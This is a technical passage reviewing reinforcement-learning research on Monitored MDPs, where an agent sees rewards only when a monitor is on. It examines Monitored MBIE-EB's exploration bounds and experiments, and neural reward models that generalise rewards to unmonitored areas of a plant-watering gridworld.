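The third step adds "observe" episodes, in which the agent tries only to observe rewards it has never seen. In these episodes, it solves a problem with the same states, actions and transitions as the Mon-MDP, but the reward is 1 when a previously unseen environment reward appears and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent can make four moves, each with or without asking, and has seen the reward only for moving right. Of its eight joint actions, the three that combine asking with moving left, up or down are now worth 1, and the other five are worth 0.

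The agent doesn't know in advance which actions will show a reward, so it uses an optimistic estimate:

$$\tilde R_{\text{obs}}(s,a) = \frac{\beta^{\text{obs}}}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}} + \begin{cases} 1 - e^{-\beta^{\text{KL}}/N(s,a)} & \text{if the agent has never seen this environment reward} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first term is the usual bonus for unfamiliar transitions. The expression with the exponential is an upper bound on the chance that this joint pair will reveal the reward after $N(s,a)$ failed tries.

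During observe episodes, the agent ignores all other rewards, including the monitor reward. It will accept any negative monitor reward and cross a cell it knows has a reward of −10 if that is the quickest way to observe an unseen reward.

The remaining "optimise" episodes use the rewards from the first two steps. At the start of episode $k$, the agent compares the number of observe episodes so far with a target, $\kappa^*(k)$. It observes if the number hasn't exceeded the target and optimises otherwise, keeping the same policy for the whole episode. The target must grow more slowly than $k$, so the share of observe episodes tends to zero.

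### Telling "rarely shown" from "never shown"

The bound in the observe reward comes from the probability of a run of failures. If an action shows its reward with probability $\mu$, then $n$ tries all fail with probability $(1-\mu)^n$. Setting this equal to $e^{-\beta}$ and solving for $\mu$ gives the bound, $1 - e^{-\beta/n}$. With $\beta = 3$, $e^{-\beta}$ is about 5%, so if $\mu$ were above the bound, $n$ tries would all fail less than 5% of the time.

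| Failed tries | Upper bound on visibility ($\beta = 3$) | Chance of this many failures if the true visibility is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 60% |
| 59 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.6% |

After one failure, the agent still treats the action as almost certain to show the reward next time, but after 100 failures it considers a visibility above 3% unlikely. As calculated earlier, if the visibility is 5%, the agent needs 90 tries to have a 99% chance of seeing the reward.

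Kazemipour and colleagues take the bound from KL-UCB, a method for bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. It suits this problem because it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ when every try has failed. A standard bound based on $1/\sqrt n$ with the same 5% threshold would still be 0.12 after 100 failures, four times the KL-UCB value, and the agent would waste many more visits. The thesis calculates KL-UCB numerically on the grounds that it has no closed form. It has none in general, but the short formula above is exact here because the observed success rate is always zero.

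The bound stays above zero however many tries fail, so an agent can learn that a reward appears less than once in 1,000 tries but not that it can never appear. The algorithm only has to search until looking further is worth less than acting on what it knows.

### How many steps it needs

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first bound on the number of steps needed to learn a Mon-MDP. It says that, for suitable settings and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

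$$V_\downarrow^{\pi_t}(s_t) \ge V_\downarrow^*(s_t) - \varepsilon$$

on all but about

$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. $V_\downarrow$ is the expected discounted total in the worst-case problem, $M_\downarrow$. $V_\downarrow^*$ is the best achievable total, $\pi_t$ is the agent's policy at step $t$, and $H$ is the maximum length of an episode. $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability with which the monitor shows a reward.

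The exceptions can fall anywhere in training, and the bound doesn't limit how bad they are. It also doesn't limit how far the policy is from optimal under the true values of rewards that never appear.

The proof has five parts:

1. The observe problem is an ordinary MDP, because the agent always sees whether a reward appeared. The existing analysis of MBIE-EB therefore limits the number of steps on which the agent searches badly.
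2. The visibility bound keeps the agent's estimate of the value of searching from being too low, with high probability.
3. If every estimated reward is within about $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2/6$ of the truth, and the transition estimates are equally accurate, then every policy's value is within $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is an accuracy of 0.0000017.
4. With the bonuses included, the values in optimise episodes are at least as high as the true values in the worst-case problem, until the agent has enough samples.
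5. At any step, either the agent's policy is close to optimal, or it has a reasonable chance of soon reaching a pair with too few samples. In the thesis, that chance is at least $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/5$ within the planning horizon, or one in 5,000 for the values above. Each such visit adds a sample, and only a limited number are needed, so the second case can't continue forever.

These steps explain the size of the bound. Halving the permitted error in an estimate takes four times as many samples, which is why step 3 contributes $1/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$. Step 5 contributes a factor of $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ because informative visits may be rare. The agent needs these samples for up to $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ joint pairs, and it takes $1/\rho$ tries on average to observe a reward once. The thesis states the same result with the horizon replaced by about $1/(1-\gamma)$, which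 raises the power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from five to six.

The printed formula is correct only if $1/\rho$ is larger than $|\mathcal S|$, the number of joint states. If every reward is visible, $\rho$ is 1 and the formula would give fewer steps than the bound for MBIE-EB in an ordinary MDP, which has an extra factor of $|\mathcal S|$. In the proof, learning the transitions requires a number of visits proportional to $|\mathcal S|$ and learning the rewards requires a number proportional to $1/\rho$, so the factor should be the larger of the two. On a 36-cell grid with the Ask monitor, $1/\rho$ is larger only when $\rho$ is below about 2.8%.

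For that grid, with 10 joint actions, episodes of 50 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and 5% visibility, the bound is about $6 \times 10^{18}$ steps before constants. The algorithm learned problems of similar size in tens of thousands of steps, so the bound is too loose for planning a training run, though it does show that the difficulty grows polynomially.

### Why the factor of 1/ρ has to be there

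Kazemipour and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on $\rho$, using a bandit problem with $k$ arms. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that, when every payoff is visible, finding an arm within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability $1-\delta$ can take at least

$$c_1 \frac{k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{c_2}{\delta}$$

pulls, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. If each payoff appears only with probability $\rho$, the bound becomes $1/\rho$ times as large. With 10 arms and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $k/\varepsilon^2$ is 1,000, and at 5% visibility it becomes 20,000.

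Only visible payoffs carry information, so the learner needs as many of them as it would need pulls in the ordinary problem. Getting each one takes $1/\rho$ pulls on average. One line of the printed proof adds two conditional averages without weighting them by their probabilities, but the result still holds because whether a payoff is visible doesn't depend on which arm the learner picked.

This lower bound concerns only $\rho$. A bandit has a single state and no future, so the bound doesn't show whether the factors of $1/\varepsilon^3$ and $1/(1-\gamma)^5$ are necessary.

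### Two gaps in the argument

The lower bound exposes a problem with the theorem's settings, which put all the observe episodes at the start of training and fix their number at about $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|/(\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5)$, regardless of $\rho$. The argument for these settings is that the agent learns how visible the rewards are by the time it has learned the transitions. But it learns each visibility only to within a small error, which isn't enough to tell a tiny probability from zero.

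Suppose the monitor shows a reward so rarely that the agent has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing it during the observe episodes. The agent will almost certainly start the optimise episodes with the lowest possible value for that reward, and it has no further observe episodes to correct this. Because the monitor can show the reward, the worst-case problem uses its true value. If the action that gives this reward is the best one, the agent can remain far from optimal forever, and the theorem is false for that problem.

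The obvious fix is to lengthen the observe phase in proportion to $1/\rho$. The overall bound would probably still hold, since it already contains that factor, but the designer would need to know in advance how rare a visible reward can be.

The other gap is in the claim that optimism alone is enough when every reward can be seen. Kazemipour and colleagues argue that optimism brings the agent back to a pair until its reward appears, but in the corridor with two coins the agent can keep coming back without ever seeing that reward.

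The proof avoids this problem through an assumption. It divides joint pairs into those that can show the environment reward and those that can't, such as moving without asking. For the second group, it counts only the bonuses for the monitor reward and the transitions. Both bonuses shrink with every visit, so the agent's optimism about such a pair would always fade.

The algorithm doesn't satisfy this assumption. Its reward bonus depends only on the environment's state and action, so visits with the monitor off don't shrink it. The algorithm matches the assumption only for rewards the agent has never seen, where the second step removes the reward bonus.

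In the full algorithm, the observe episodes therefore get the agent out of the corridor. The agent pushes the button because that is the only way to see the coins. The first step alone is enough if every visit has some chance of showing the reward, as with the Full-Random monitor, but not in every solvable problem.

Rewards that the agent has seen only once need more care. After the first sighting, the agent stops applying the lowest-value rule and stops searching for that reward, and its estimate is the one value it saw. Suppose the robot can use cleaning product A, which earns 1 on 60% of uses and 0 otherwise, or product B, which earns 1 on 40%. Asking carries a penalty of 0.2. After one sighting of each, there is a 16% chance that B has earned 1 and A has earned 0. In that case B looks better, because both have the same reward bonus, and using B without asking gives no evidence to the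 contrary.

The transition bonus can help the robot in two ways. In observe episodes, it keeps sending the robot to the joint actions it has tried least, which include asking about A and B. In optimise episodes, it can also make asking worthwhile while it exceeds the fee. With the theorem's $\beta$, the bonus would exceed the fee for millions of requests, but the experiments use $\beta = 0.0005$, far below the fee of 0.2. The proof relies on neither effect. A more direct remedy would be to keep searching for a reward until the agent has seen it a set number of times.

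### Tests against Directed-E²

Kazemipour and colleagues replaced the theorem's settings with practical ones. Before each episode, the agent runs 50 rounds of value iteration, starting from its previous values. The bonus scales grow slowly with the number of visits, and the target number of observe episodes grows as the logarithm of the episode number. The comparison used 30 random seeds per problem. Every 100 steps, they paused training and averaged the current greedy policy's discounted return over 100 episodes.

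The first experiment tested whether the algorithm explores well in River Swim when every reward is visible. Monitored MBIE-EB did significantly better than Directed-E². Strehl and Littman's MBIE-EB should do well on River Swim, since earlier researchers designed the task to demonstrate that method's exploration. Directed-E² also starts slowly, because its early random actions rarely get the agent upstream.

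The other tests used Bottleneck, the grid where some cells have a hidden reward of −10. The best worst-case policy avoids these cells and a visible snake, switches the monitor off if it started on, and takes the shortest route to the treasure. When the Button monitor reliably showed all the other rewards, Monitored MBIE-EB found this policy. Directed-E² did not, because its reward model starts with random values.

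When the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time it was on, Monitored MBIE-EB still found the policy, but much more slowly. It didn't treat the rarely shown rewards as hidden ones.

Pessimistic starting values fix that failure, but Monitored MBIE-EB was still faster than Directed-E² with such values, especially on monitors with many states and actions. It was also faster when Kazemipour and colleagues cut visibility to 80%, 20% and 5%.

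Monitored MBIE-EB did significantly better than Directed-E² on 43 of the 48 problems that Parisi and colleagues had used to test Directed-E², and about the same on the other five. Every reward in these problems can be seen, so assuming the worst about rewards that can never be seen gave Monitored MBIE-EB no advantage in the final policy.

These results mainly measure learning speed. On the 2×11 two-room grid with the Level Up monitor, Kazemipour and colleagues trained both algorithms for 20,000 steps, whereas Parisi and colleagues had trained Directed-E² for 100,000. An algorithm that needs 50,000 steps to reach the best policy would appear to fail in the shorter test.

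The published settings also suggest that agents rarely alternated between observing and optimising in the tests. The target number of observe episodes is $\log_{1.005} k$, or about 200 times the natural logarithm of the episode number, so an agent that follows it spends nearly all of its first 1,460 episodes observing. In River Swim, every episode lasts 200 steps, so 20,000 steps contain only 100 episodes, and the target by then is 923. In grids with a 50-step limit, the agent would reach the first regular optimise episodes within 20,000 steps only if its episodes averaged fewer than 14 steps.

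The scored policy must therefore be the one the agent computes for optimising, even if it rarely followed that policy in training. As with Directed-E², the tests show how good a policy the algorithm can learn from its exploration, but give little information about how much reward it earns while learning.

### Which steps matter

Kazemipour and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm and tested what remained on Bottleneck, with six different monitors.

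| Version | All rewards can be seen | Some never appear, the rest always do when the agent looks | Some never appear, the rest appear on 5% of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bonuses only | Succeeds | Fails | Not tested |
| With the lowest value for unseen rewards | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| With observe episodes as well | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

In the second column, the version with only bonuses kept visiting the cells with hidden rewards. Adding the lowest-value rule solved this, because one visit is enough to show whether a reward appears. In the last column, the agent learns almost nothing from one visit, and it gave up on rewards it could have seen. These results match the reasons for adding each step.

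The first version can succeed in Bottleneck when all rewards can be seen because Bottleneck is easier than the corridor example. Its Button monitor is already on at the start of about half the episodes. In the corridor, the monitor is off at the start, and going to the button first delays the near coin by a step, so the first version gives that plan a slightly lower value. With Bottleneck's Ask monitor, the first version gives an unseen reward the same high starting value whether or not the agent asks, so the fee doesn't deter the agent, and it will soon ask if it breaks ties at random. Bottleneck's rewards are also fixed numbers, so the agent needs to see each one only once to learn it.

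No experiment tested Directed-E² with a learned transition model, or Monitored MBIE-EB without one. So it is unclear how much of the improvement over Directed-E² comes from searching for hidden rewards and how much from planning with a model, which would help in any MDP.

### When the designer knows the monitor

A designer often knows how the monitor works, even if the environment is unfamiliar. The owner of the household robot knows where the sensors are and when someone is home. A model-based agent can use this knowledge by putting the true monitor rewards, monitor transitions and chances of seeing a reward into its model. A method like Directed-E² has no obvious way to use it, because it doesn't represent those quantities separately.

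In observe episodes, the agent then uses the probability that a joint action will show the reward, instead of a bound based on past failures to see it, so it needs no visits to learn that a reward never appears. That could prevent many unseen penalties in a house with a dangerous unmonitored cell. The printed formula for this version omits the condition that the agent hasn't already seen the reward. This is presumably a slip, since without the condition the agent could earn as much by looking at the same reward repeatedly as by finding new ones.

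The agent remains uncertain only about the environment. The joint transition probability is the monitor's multiplied by the environment's, and the agent already knows the monitor's. Its bonuses can therefore depend on how often it has tried each environment state-action pair, regardless of the monitor's state and action. On the Empty grid with four experts, this leaves 180 environment pairs to explore instead of 2,880 joint pairs.

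On Bottleneck with 5% visibility and the Button monitor, Monitored MBIE-EB needed 30% fewer steps on average when it already knew how the monitor worked. With the monitor known, it also learned about as quickly with four experts as with the simple Ask monitor. Much of the difficulty of the larger monitors therefore seems to come from learning how they work.

The 30% may understate the benefit for a system that faces many tasks under the same monitor, which would have to learn the monitor only once. But a wrong description could be worse than none. If a designer says a sensor covers no part of the bedroom when it covers half, the agent has no reason to look there and will keep assuming the lowest value for rewards it could have seen. Kazemipour and colleagues tested only correct descriptions.

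### When to stop looking

The algorithm's behaviour depends on how fast the number of observe episodes grows, and there is no good rule for choosing this rate. With the logarithmic target, the agent never stops running observe episodes. It has run about 1,850 by episode 10,000 and about 2,770 by episode 1,000,000, or 0.3% of the total. Every reward that can appear will eventually appear if the agent keeps reaching it.

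Finding a rarely shown reward can take a very long time. Suppose a coin ends the episode and its reward appears once in 1,000 tries. The agent gets at most one try per episode, and it needs 4,603 tries for a 99% chance of seeing the reward. The logarithmic target reaches 4,603 after about nine billion episodes. A target equal to the square root of the episode number would reach it after 21 million, but would also send the agent to hidden penalties much more often. The constant target in the theorem avoids this delay but requires an enormous search at the start.

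The tuned visibility bound is another compromise. The experiments use a scale, $\beta^{\text{KL}}$, of 0.05 instead of a value such as 3. After one failure, the bound is only about 5%, which is too low to be a cautious upper limit. It still makes the agent search because the competing transition bonus has a scale of 0.0005. If we ignore the slow growth of both scales, the search bonus for an unseen reward stays larger than the transition bonus for the same pair until about 10,000 tries have failed.

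Kazemipour and colleagues tuned these scales by hand for each environment. The values they report are the same across environments except for the starting value for River Swim, so the method may not be very sensitive to them. But all the environments are small and use similar rewards. Someone with a different problem would have to choose the settings by trial and error, which requires a way to score policies. Scoring them may be hard if the rewards are also hidden from the designer.

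Deciding when to stop looking for hidden rewards is an optimal stopping problem, in which each further try takes time and is less likely to succeed. Kazemipour and colleagues suggest that results on optimal stopping could improve both the bound and the algorithm. They would also prefer a single objective that balances searching and acting, instead of two sets of values and a schedule for switching between them.

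Kazemipour's thesis adds that if an agent assumes the lowest reward and the true reward is higher, its regret may never stop growing. It suggests that the agent could choose its assumptions about unobservable rewards at random instead of always being pessimistic. A coin flip between −10 and 1 would still be arbitrary, but the minimax-regret example with LEFT and UP showed that randomising can reduce the largest expected loss.

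The method also relies on explicit counts, so it needs a list of states and many visits to each. To extend the exploration bonuses to large problems, the thesis proposes replacing the counts with pseudocounts, which estimate how familiar a state is from its similarity to states the agent has visited. The rule for unseen rewards would need more thought, because in a large problem almost every state is new, and an agent that assumed the worst about all of them could hardly act.

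## Extending learned rewards to situations that were never monitored

Directed-E² and Monitored MBIE-EB both use tables, so neither suits large problems. Mohammedalamen and Bowling replace the tables with neural networks, which can extend a reward seen in one place to similar places, and test the networks on their plant-watering robot.

### A grid with too many states to list

At each step on the ten-by-ten grid, the robot can move one cell in any of four directions, water, or stay where it is. All eight plants start fully dry. Watering a fully or partly dry plant earns 1 and makes it one level wetter, watering a wet plant earns −1, and spilling water on the floor earns −0.2. On each step there is a 5% chance that a randomly chosen plant dries by one level. An episode lasts 100 steps, so the robot can earn 16 by watering the initially dry plants and, on average, up to about five more as plants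 dry out.

The published paper reports more than $10^{21}$ states, counting two layouts as different even if the only difference is that two identical plants have swapped places. Counting such layouts once leaves about $10^{17}$ states, still far too many for a table.

The networks receive a picture instead of a state number. It shows the 11 by 11 cells centred on the robot, with six numbers for each cell: one for the robot's location, three for the kind of plant, one for dryness and one for walls. An ordinary plant has the code [1,1,0], and bare floor [0,0,0]. From most positions the picture misses part of the grid, but the cell that the robot waters is always in the same place in it, so watering a plant in one corner looks much like watering a plant in another, apart from the walls.

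### Two networks in place of two tables

One network is the reward model. It takes the environment's state and action and predicts the environment reward. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to reduce the squared error

$$\big(\hat R(s^e_t,a^e_t;\theta) - \hat r^e_t\big)^2,$$

using only the steps on which the monitor showed a reward. The other is a deep Q-network, which takes the joint state and estimates the value of every joint action. Its target for each step is the prediction plus the monitor reward and the discounted value of what follows:

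$$\hat R(s^e_t,a^e_t;\theta) + r^m_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a)$$

This is the tabular update with a network's prediction in place of the average. The Q-network trains on random batches from a memory of the last million steps. The final term comes from a copy of the Q-network that changes less often, which keeps the target from shifting at every update.

The reward model never receives the monitor's state. If it did, that input would be "on" in every training example, and the training data wouldn't determine what the network predicted when it was "off". Leaving it out builds in the Mon-MDP's rule that an action earns the same reward whether or not the owner is present.

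The convergence proof for the tabular method doesn't extend to these networks, so the evidence for them is experimental. The robot uses a simple exploration method, acting at random with a probability that falls from 1 to 0.1. Mohammedalamen and Bowling describe these grids as relatively easy to explore, so the experiments test how well the networks fill in missing rewards but provide little evidence about how to find them.

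### When the robot can ask

The first experiment uses the Ask monitor, with the usual monitor reward of −0.2 for asking. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared the reward model with two simpler rules, one that treats ⊥ as 0 and one that skips the update. They tuned each method's settings separately and ran each method with ten random seeds for ten million steps.

The robot with the reward model soon stopped asking to see rewards, and its total reward came close to the best achievable. Under the other two rules, the robot kept asking, despite the penalty. The paper scores each method by the area under its training curve, which is larger when a method learns faster or performs better at the end. With the best settings tried, the reward model scored 20.0, treating ⊥ as 0 scored 14.3, and skipping the update scored −0.9.

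These scores are noisier than their printed intervals suggest. The rule that reads ⊥ as 0 doesn't use a reward model, yet its score in the tuning table ranges from 9.7 to 14.3 as the reward model's learning rate varies. The reward model's lead is still larger than this range.

The paper may have swapped its descriptions of how the two baselines fail. According to the paper, the robot that treated ⊥ as 0 asked on every step, and the one that skipped updates asked only when watering. In the nine-cell grids of the first Mon-MDP paper, the baselines did the opposite, and the scores fit that older pattern better. Asking on all 100 steps loses about 12.7 in discounted reward, while asking only when watering a dry plant loses a fifth of what the watering earns. The main result doesn't depend on which description is right, because neither robot learned to water without asking.

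### When half the room has no monitor

In the second experiment, the robot can't ask. A monitor shows every reward in the left half of the room and none in the right half, so the reward model trains only on examples from the left. Each half contains the same number of plants.

The robot watered plants correctly in both halves and earned about the same reward in each. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute a very small difference to the walls, which look different from the two sides. The reward model's average squared error on the right was 1.004 ± 0.013 times its error on the left.

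The simpler rules did worse. When the robot treated ⊥ as 0, it watered only the left half and often spilled water on the floor. When it skipped updates, it watered some plants on the right but avoided those near the walls. Even without a reward model, a Q-network extends some of its behaviour to the unmonitored half, but less reliably.

A robot that followed the worst-case rule would have assigned −1 to every watering on the right, so it would have done nothing useful there and given up half of the available reward.

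### How an "unsolvable" problem was solved

Under the 2024 definition, the half-room problem is unsolvable because no policy is optimal for every reward function that fits what the robot can see. The plants on the right might need water, or watering them might earn −1, and the robot would observe the same things either way. Even so, it learned a policy close to the best one.

This doesn't contradict the definition. Suppose someone built a second room with the same layout, but with artificial plants on the right, where every watering earns −1. A robot trained there would see the same rewards as before and learn the same behaviour. It would water the right half just as often and lose about 8 instead of gaining about 8. No algorithm can do well in both rooms, as the theory requires.

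Let $[M]$ be the set of reward functions that fit everything the robot could observe. The network succeeded because it favoured one of them. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of reward functions that make the reward for watering depend only on what is in the watered cell and how dry it is. In the left half, the robot sees the reward for watering a dry plant, a partly dry plant, a wet plant and the floor. Only one function in $\mathcal F$ agrees with all four, so $[M] \cap \mathcal F$ has a single member. A problem with only one possible reward function is always solvable.

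The program does not specify $\mathcal F$ explicitly. The assumption that similar things earn similar rewards came from the centred picture, from network layers that treat all parts of the picture alike, and from the tendency of training to settle on smooth solutions. The agent never observed a reward from the right half, so it could not test the assumption there. The assumption held because the designers made both halves work the same way.

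Someone with a real problem therefore has to judge whether there is reason to expect the same rewards in monitored and unmonitored places. Gravity and plant biology don't change when the owner leaves the room, so the assumption seems safe for overwatering. It seems much less safe if the owner put the monitor in one room because the rooms differ.

### Cacti that appear only where nobody looks

The third experiment violates this assumption. The monitored half contains four plants, and the unmonitored half has four plants and four cacti. Watering a cactus earns −1, but the robot never sees this penalty. Cacti have their own code, [0,1,1], so the network has the information to tell them from plants.

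The robot watered the cacti about as often as it watered the plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralisation.

A much simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose the model predicts a reward by multiplying each of the three code numbers by a weight, then adding the results and a constant. Watering the floor, [0,0,0], earns −0.2, so the constant must be −0.2. Watering a dry plant, [1,1,0], earns 1, so the first two weights must add up to 1.2. The monitored rewards don't determine how to split the 1.2 or limit the third weight. The smallest weights that fit are 0.6, 0.6 and 0. These predict $0.6 + 0 - 0.2 = 0.4$ for a cactus, so the robot waters it. A third weight of −1.4 would fit the monitored rewards equally well and correctly predict −1.

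Even the restricted set $\mathcal F$ now does not determine the reward for watering a cactus. The overlap contains many reward functions that imply different actions, and training selects one of them with no indication that others were possible.

### Measuring overgeneralisation

Mohammedalamen and Bowling define overgeneralisation as the reward model's average squared error where rewards are hidden, divided by its average squared error where they are visible:

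$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R(s^e,a^e;\theta) - r^e)^2 \mid \hat r^e = \bot\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R(s^e,a^e;\theta) - r^e)^2 \mid \hat r^e = r^e\big]}$$

They interpret a ratio near 1 as good generalisation, a ratio far above 1 as overgeneralisation, and a ratio below 1 as underfitting, meaning the model has not learned the visible rewards well enough.

The ratio of the error on the cacti to the error on visible rewards was 2.05 billion, which reflects a tiny denominator as much as a large error. The error on the cacti is a few tenths at most. If it were 0.2, the error on visible rewards would be about $10^{-10}$. Had training stopped when the error on visible rewards was 0.001, the ratio would have been 200, and the robot would have watered the same cacti. The ratio keeps growing as training continues because the network keeps improving its nearly perfect predictions of visible rewards.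 The reported margin of error is $6.83 \times 10^{13}$, about 33,000 times the ratio, so the figure has no useful precision.

Ratios near 1 have the opposite problem, since a model that is equally bad everywhere also scores 1. The 1.004 in the half-room test does indicate success, because both errors fell almost to zero, but the ratio alone doesn't show that. The most informative result for the cacti is that their error stayed high while the error on plants in the same unmonitored half fell.

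A designer can calculate the ratio only in a simulator, because the numerator requires the hidden rewards. The ratio can help designers compare methods before deployment, but they can't use it to detect when a deployed robot encounters its first cactus.

### Caution from disagreement

The robot could tell that it is guessing if many reward models fit the visible rewards equally well but disagree about a new plant. The fourth experiment, the botanical garden, uses this idea. The monitored half has four plants and four cacti, so the robot can now see that watering a cactus is a mistake. The unmonitored half has four of each, plus four novel plants whose codes come from the five combinations the robot has never seen with a reward.

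Mohammedalamen and Bowling adapt a method called *k*-of-*N* from earlier work on caution in ordinary MDPs. It has four steps:

1. Train 500 reward models on the visible rewards, each from different random starting parameters.
2. Draw $N$ of them, and have each predict the reward for the same situation.
3. Average the $k$ lowest predictions and discard the rest.
4. Repeat this 50 times, average the results, and use that average as the reward when training the Q-network.

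With $N = 10$, the 50 rounds use 500 models. A smaller ratio $k/N$ is more cautious. 10-of-10 is the plain average of the predictions, 5-of-10 averages the worse half, and 1-of-10 uses only the worst. This approximates conditional value at risk, a standard measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes up to a chosen fraction.

If all ten models predict roughly 1 for watering a dry plant, the lowest prediction is also about 1, so caution doesn't change the estimate. If their predictions for an unfamiliar plant are spread evenly from −1 to 1, 10-of-10 gives 0, 5-of-10 gives −0.56 and 1-of-10 gives −1.

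The weighted-sum model also explains why the networks would agree about familiar plants and disagree about novel ones. With cacti visible, the second and third weights must add up to −0.8, and the smallest weights that fit are 1.07, 0.13 and −0.93. But adding any number to the first and third weights and subtracting it from the second changes the prediction for every novel plant without changing the predictions for plants and cacti. Models with different starting weights end up with different values of that number.

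The table gives this simple model's predicted reward for watering each kind of plant, followed by the average number of waterings per episode that Mohammedalamen and Bowling measured over 30 seeds.

| Kind of plant | Simple model's prediction | One reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 1.00 | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 1.00 | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
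| Novel [1,0,0] | 0.87 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Novel [1,1,1] | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Novel [0,1,0] | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Novel [1,0,1] | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Novel [0,0,1] | −1.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only one novel plant, [1,0,0], received much water. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the network treats it as a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of the code for a cactus. The most cautious policy cut watering of this plant from 4.01 to 0.75 per episode.

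That headline figure is shaky. The 95% interval for the 4.01 runs from 0.81 to 8.02, probably because rates for the plant were very high in some of the 30 single models and very low in others. The paper gives the ratio as 0.19, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.20, but this can't include the uncertainty in the single model's rate. Dividing 0.75 by the two ends of that rate's interval gives ratios of 0.93 and 0.09.

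Averaging also accounts for most of the drop. The 10-of-10 policy does not favor safety, yet it waters the plant only 1.23 times per episode (interval 1.10 to 1.37). Adding caution with 5-of-10 lowers this by a third, to 0.82 (0.73 to 0.90), and the two intervals don't overlap. Moving to 1-of-10 makes little further difference, and its interval of 0.69 to 0.80 overlaps with that of 5-of-10.

Caution also reduces useful work. The 5-of-10 policy watered ordinary plants about 11% less than 10-of-10 did, and 1-of-10 watered them about 12% less. All three ensemble policies still watered ordinary plants more often than the single reward model did, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute to the greater accuracy of a group of models. The reduction seems reasonable if watering the strange plant might kill it. However, the results include the number of waterings but not the rewards they earned,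 so they show that the robot became more hesitant but not that hesitating was right.

### What the ensemble can miss

The method works only if the models disagree. In the third experiment, the simple model predicted 0.4 for a cactus. If the starting weights were small, nearly all 500 models would predict close to that, and even the lowest of ten would be positive, so the robot would go on watering cacti. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested caution only in the botanical garden, where the monitored half included both a plant that needs water and one that doesn't. It is unknown whether the method would have protected the unseen cacti, which is the harder case.

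The algorithm as printed in the paper also ranks the predictions separately for each situation, so the worst case for each plant can come from a different model. The result can be more pessimistic than any single model. Suppose one model predicts +2 for plant A and −1 for plant B, and another predicts the reverse. Both models predict a total of +1 for watering both plants, but the lowest prediction for each plant is −1, so a 1-of-2 policy waters neither. This difference doesn't arise under the minimax rule for tables, because every hidden reward can take its lowest value at the same time.

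Training 500 models at ten minutes each took about 83 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with three hours for an agent in the other experiments. Suggested ways to estimate uncertainty with less computation include networks that contain random noise.

Performance can also decline with long training. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling ran the asking experiment past six million steps, the robot's reward fell and it began asking again. In the half-room, rewards fell in both halves after five to seven million steps. They suspect plasticity loss, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn, but call the evidence preliminary. Another possible cause in the asking experiment is that once the robot stops asking, it sees rewards only on its random actions, about 5% of steps, so the reward model gets little new data. That can't explain the decline in the half-room, where the robot sees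 rewards throughout the left side. Whatever the cause, a designer would need to know when to stop training, which is hard to judge if the designer can't see the rewards either.

### Beyond gridworlds

All four experiments use a ten-by-ten grid, and no paper from 2026 appears to apply Mon-MDPs to a language model or a physical robot. Mohammedalamen and Bowling list industrial automation and autonomous robots as future work. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed agents should keep learning as long as they receive reliable feedback. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is scored by many instruments in the factory but gets only sporadic feedback in a home, and it cites Mon-MDPs as the formal version of this problem. It also notes that the convergence results assume a Markov monitor, and that monitors whose behaviour depends on the whole past remain an open problem.

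The closest work on language models also deals with missing rewards, but it has no monitor that the learner can influence. In *MemReward* (2026), the training program scores only 20% of a model's answers. A second network links each unscored answer to similar scored ones and predicts its reward from them. With this method, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 96.6% of the performance it had with full scoring, and one with 3 billion reached 97.3%. The result supports the half-room finding at a larger scale, since scored and unscored answers come from the same model. It doesn't test a case like the cacti, where the unscored part contains a kind of mistake that the scored part lacks.

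Robots face a similar shortage of rewards, because nobody scores the movements they make at work. *Dream2Reward* (2026) trains a model only on successful demonstrations. The model predicts how the scene should change if the task is going well, and the robot's reward depends on how closely the actual change matches. This can penalise a stalled or misdirected movement even though the training data contain no failures. Because this way of filling in rewards counts departures from known success against the robot, the robot would probably be cautious around an unfamiliar plant.

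A learned reward model can also be accurate on average and still be a poor substitute for seeing the reward. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, study agents with several goals. Suppose an agent has two goals and its score is the lower of its two totals. Its first action earns (4,0) or (0,4) with equal probability, and its second action can add either (4,0) or (0,4). If the agent sees the first reward, it can even out the totals and score 4. A reward model predicts only the average, (2,2), so the agent can't tell which goal is behind. It has to guess, and scores 2 on average. It would do better with a different first action that leads to a certain (3,3), for a score of 3.

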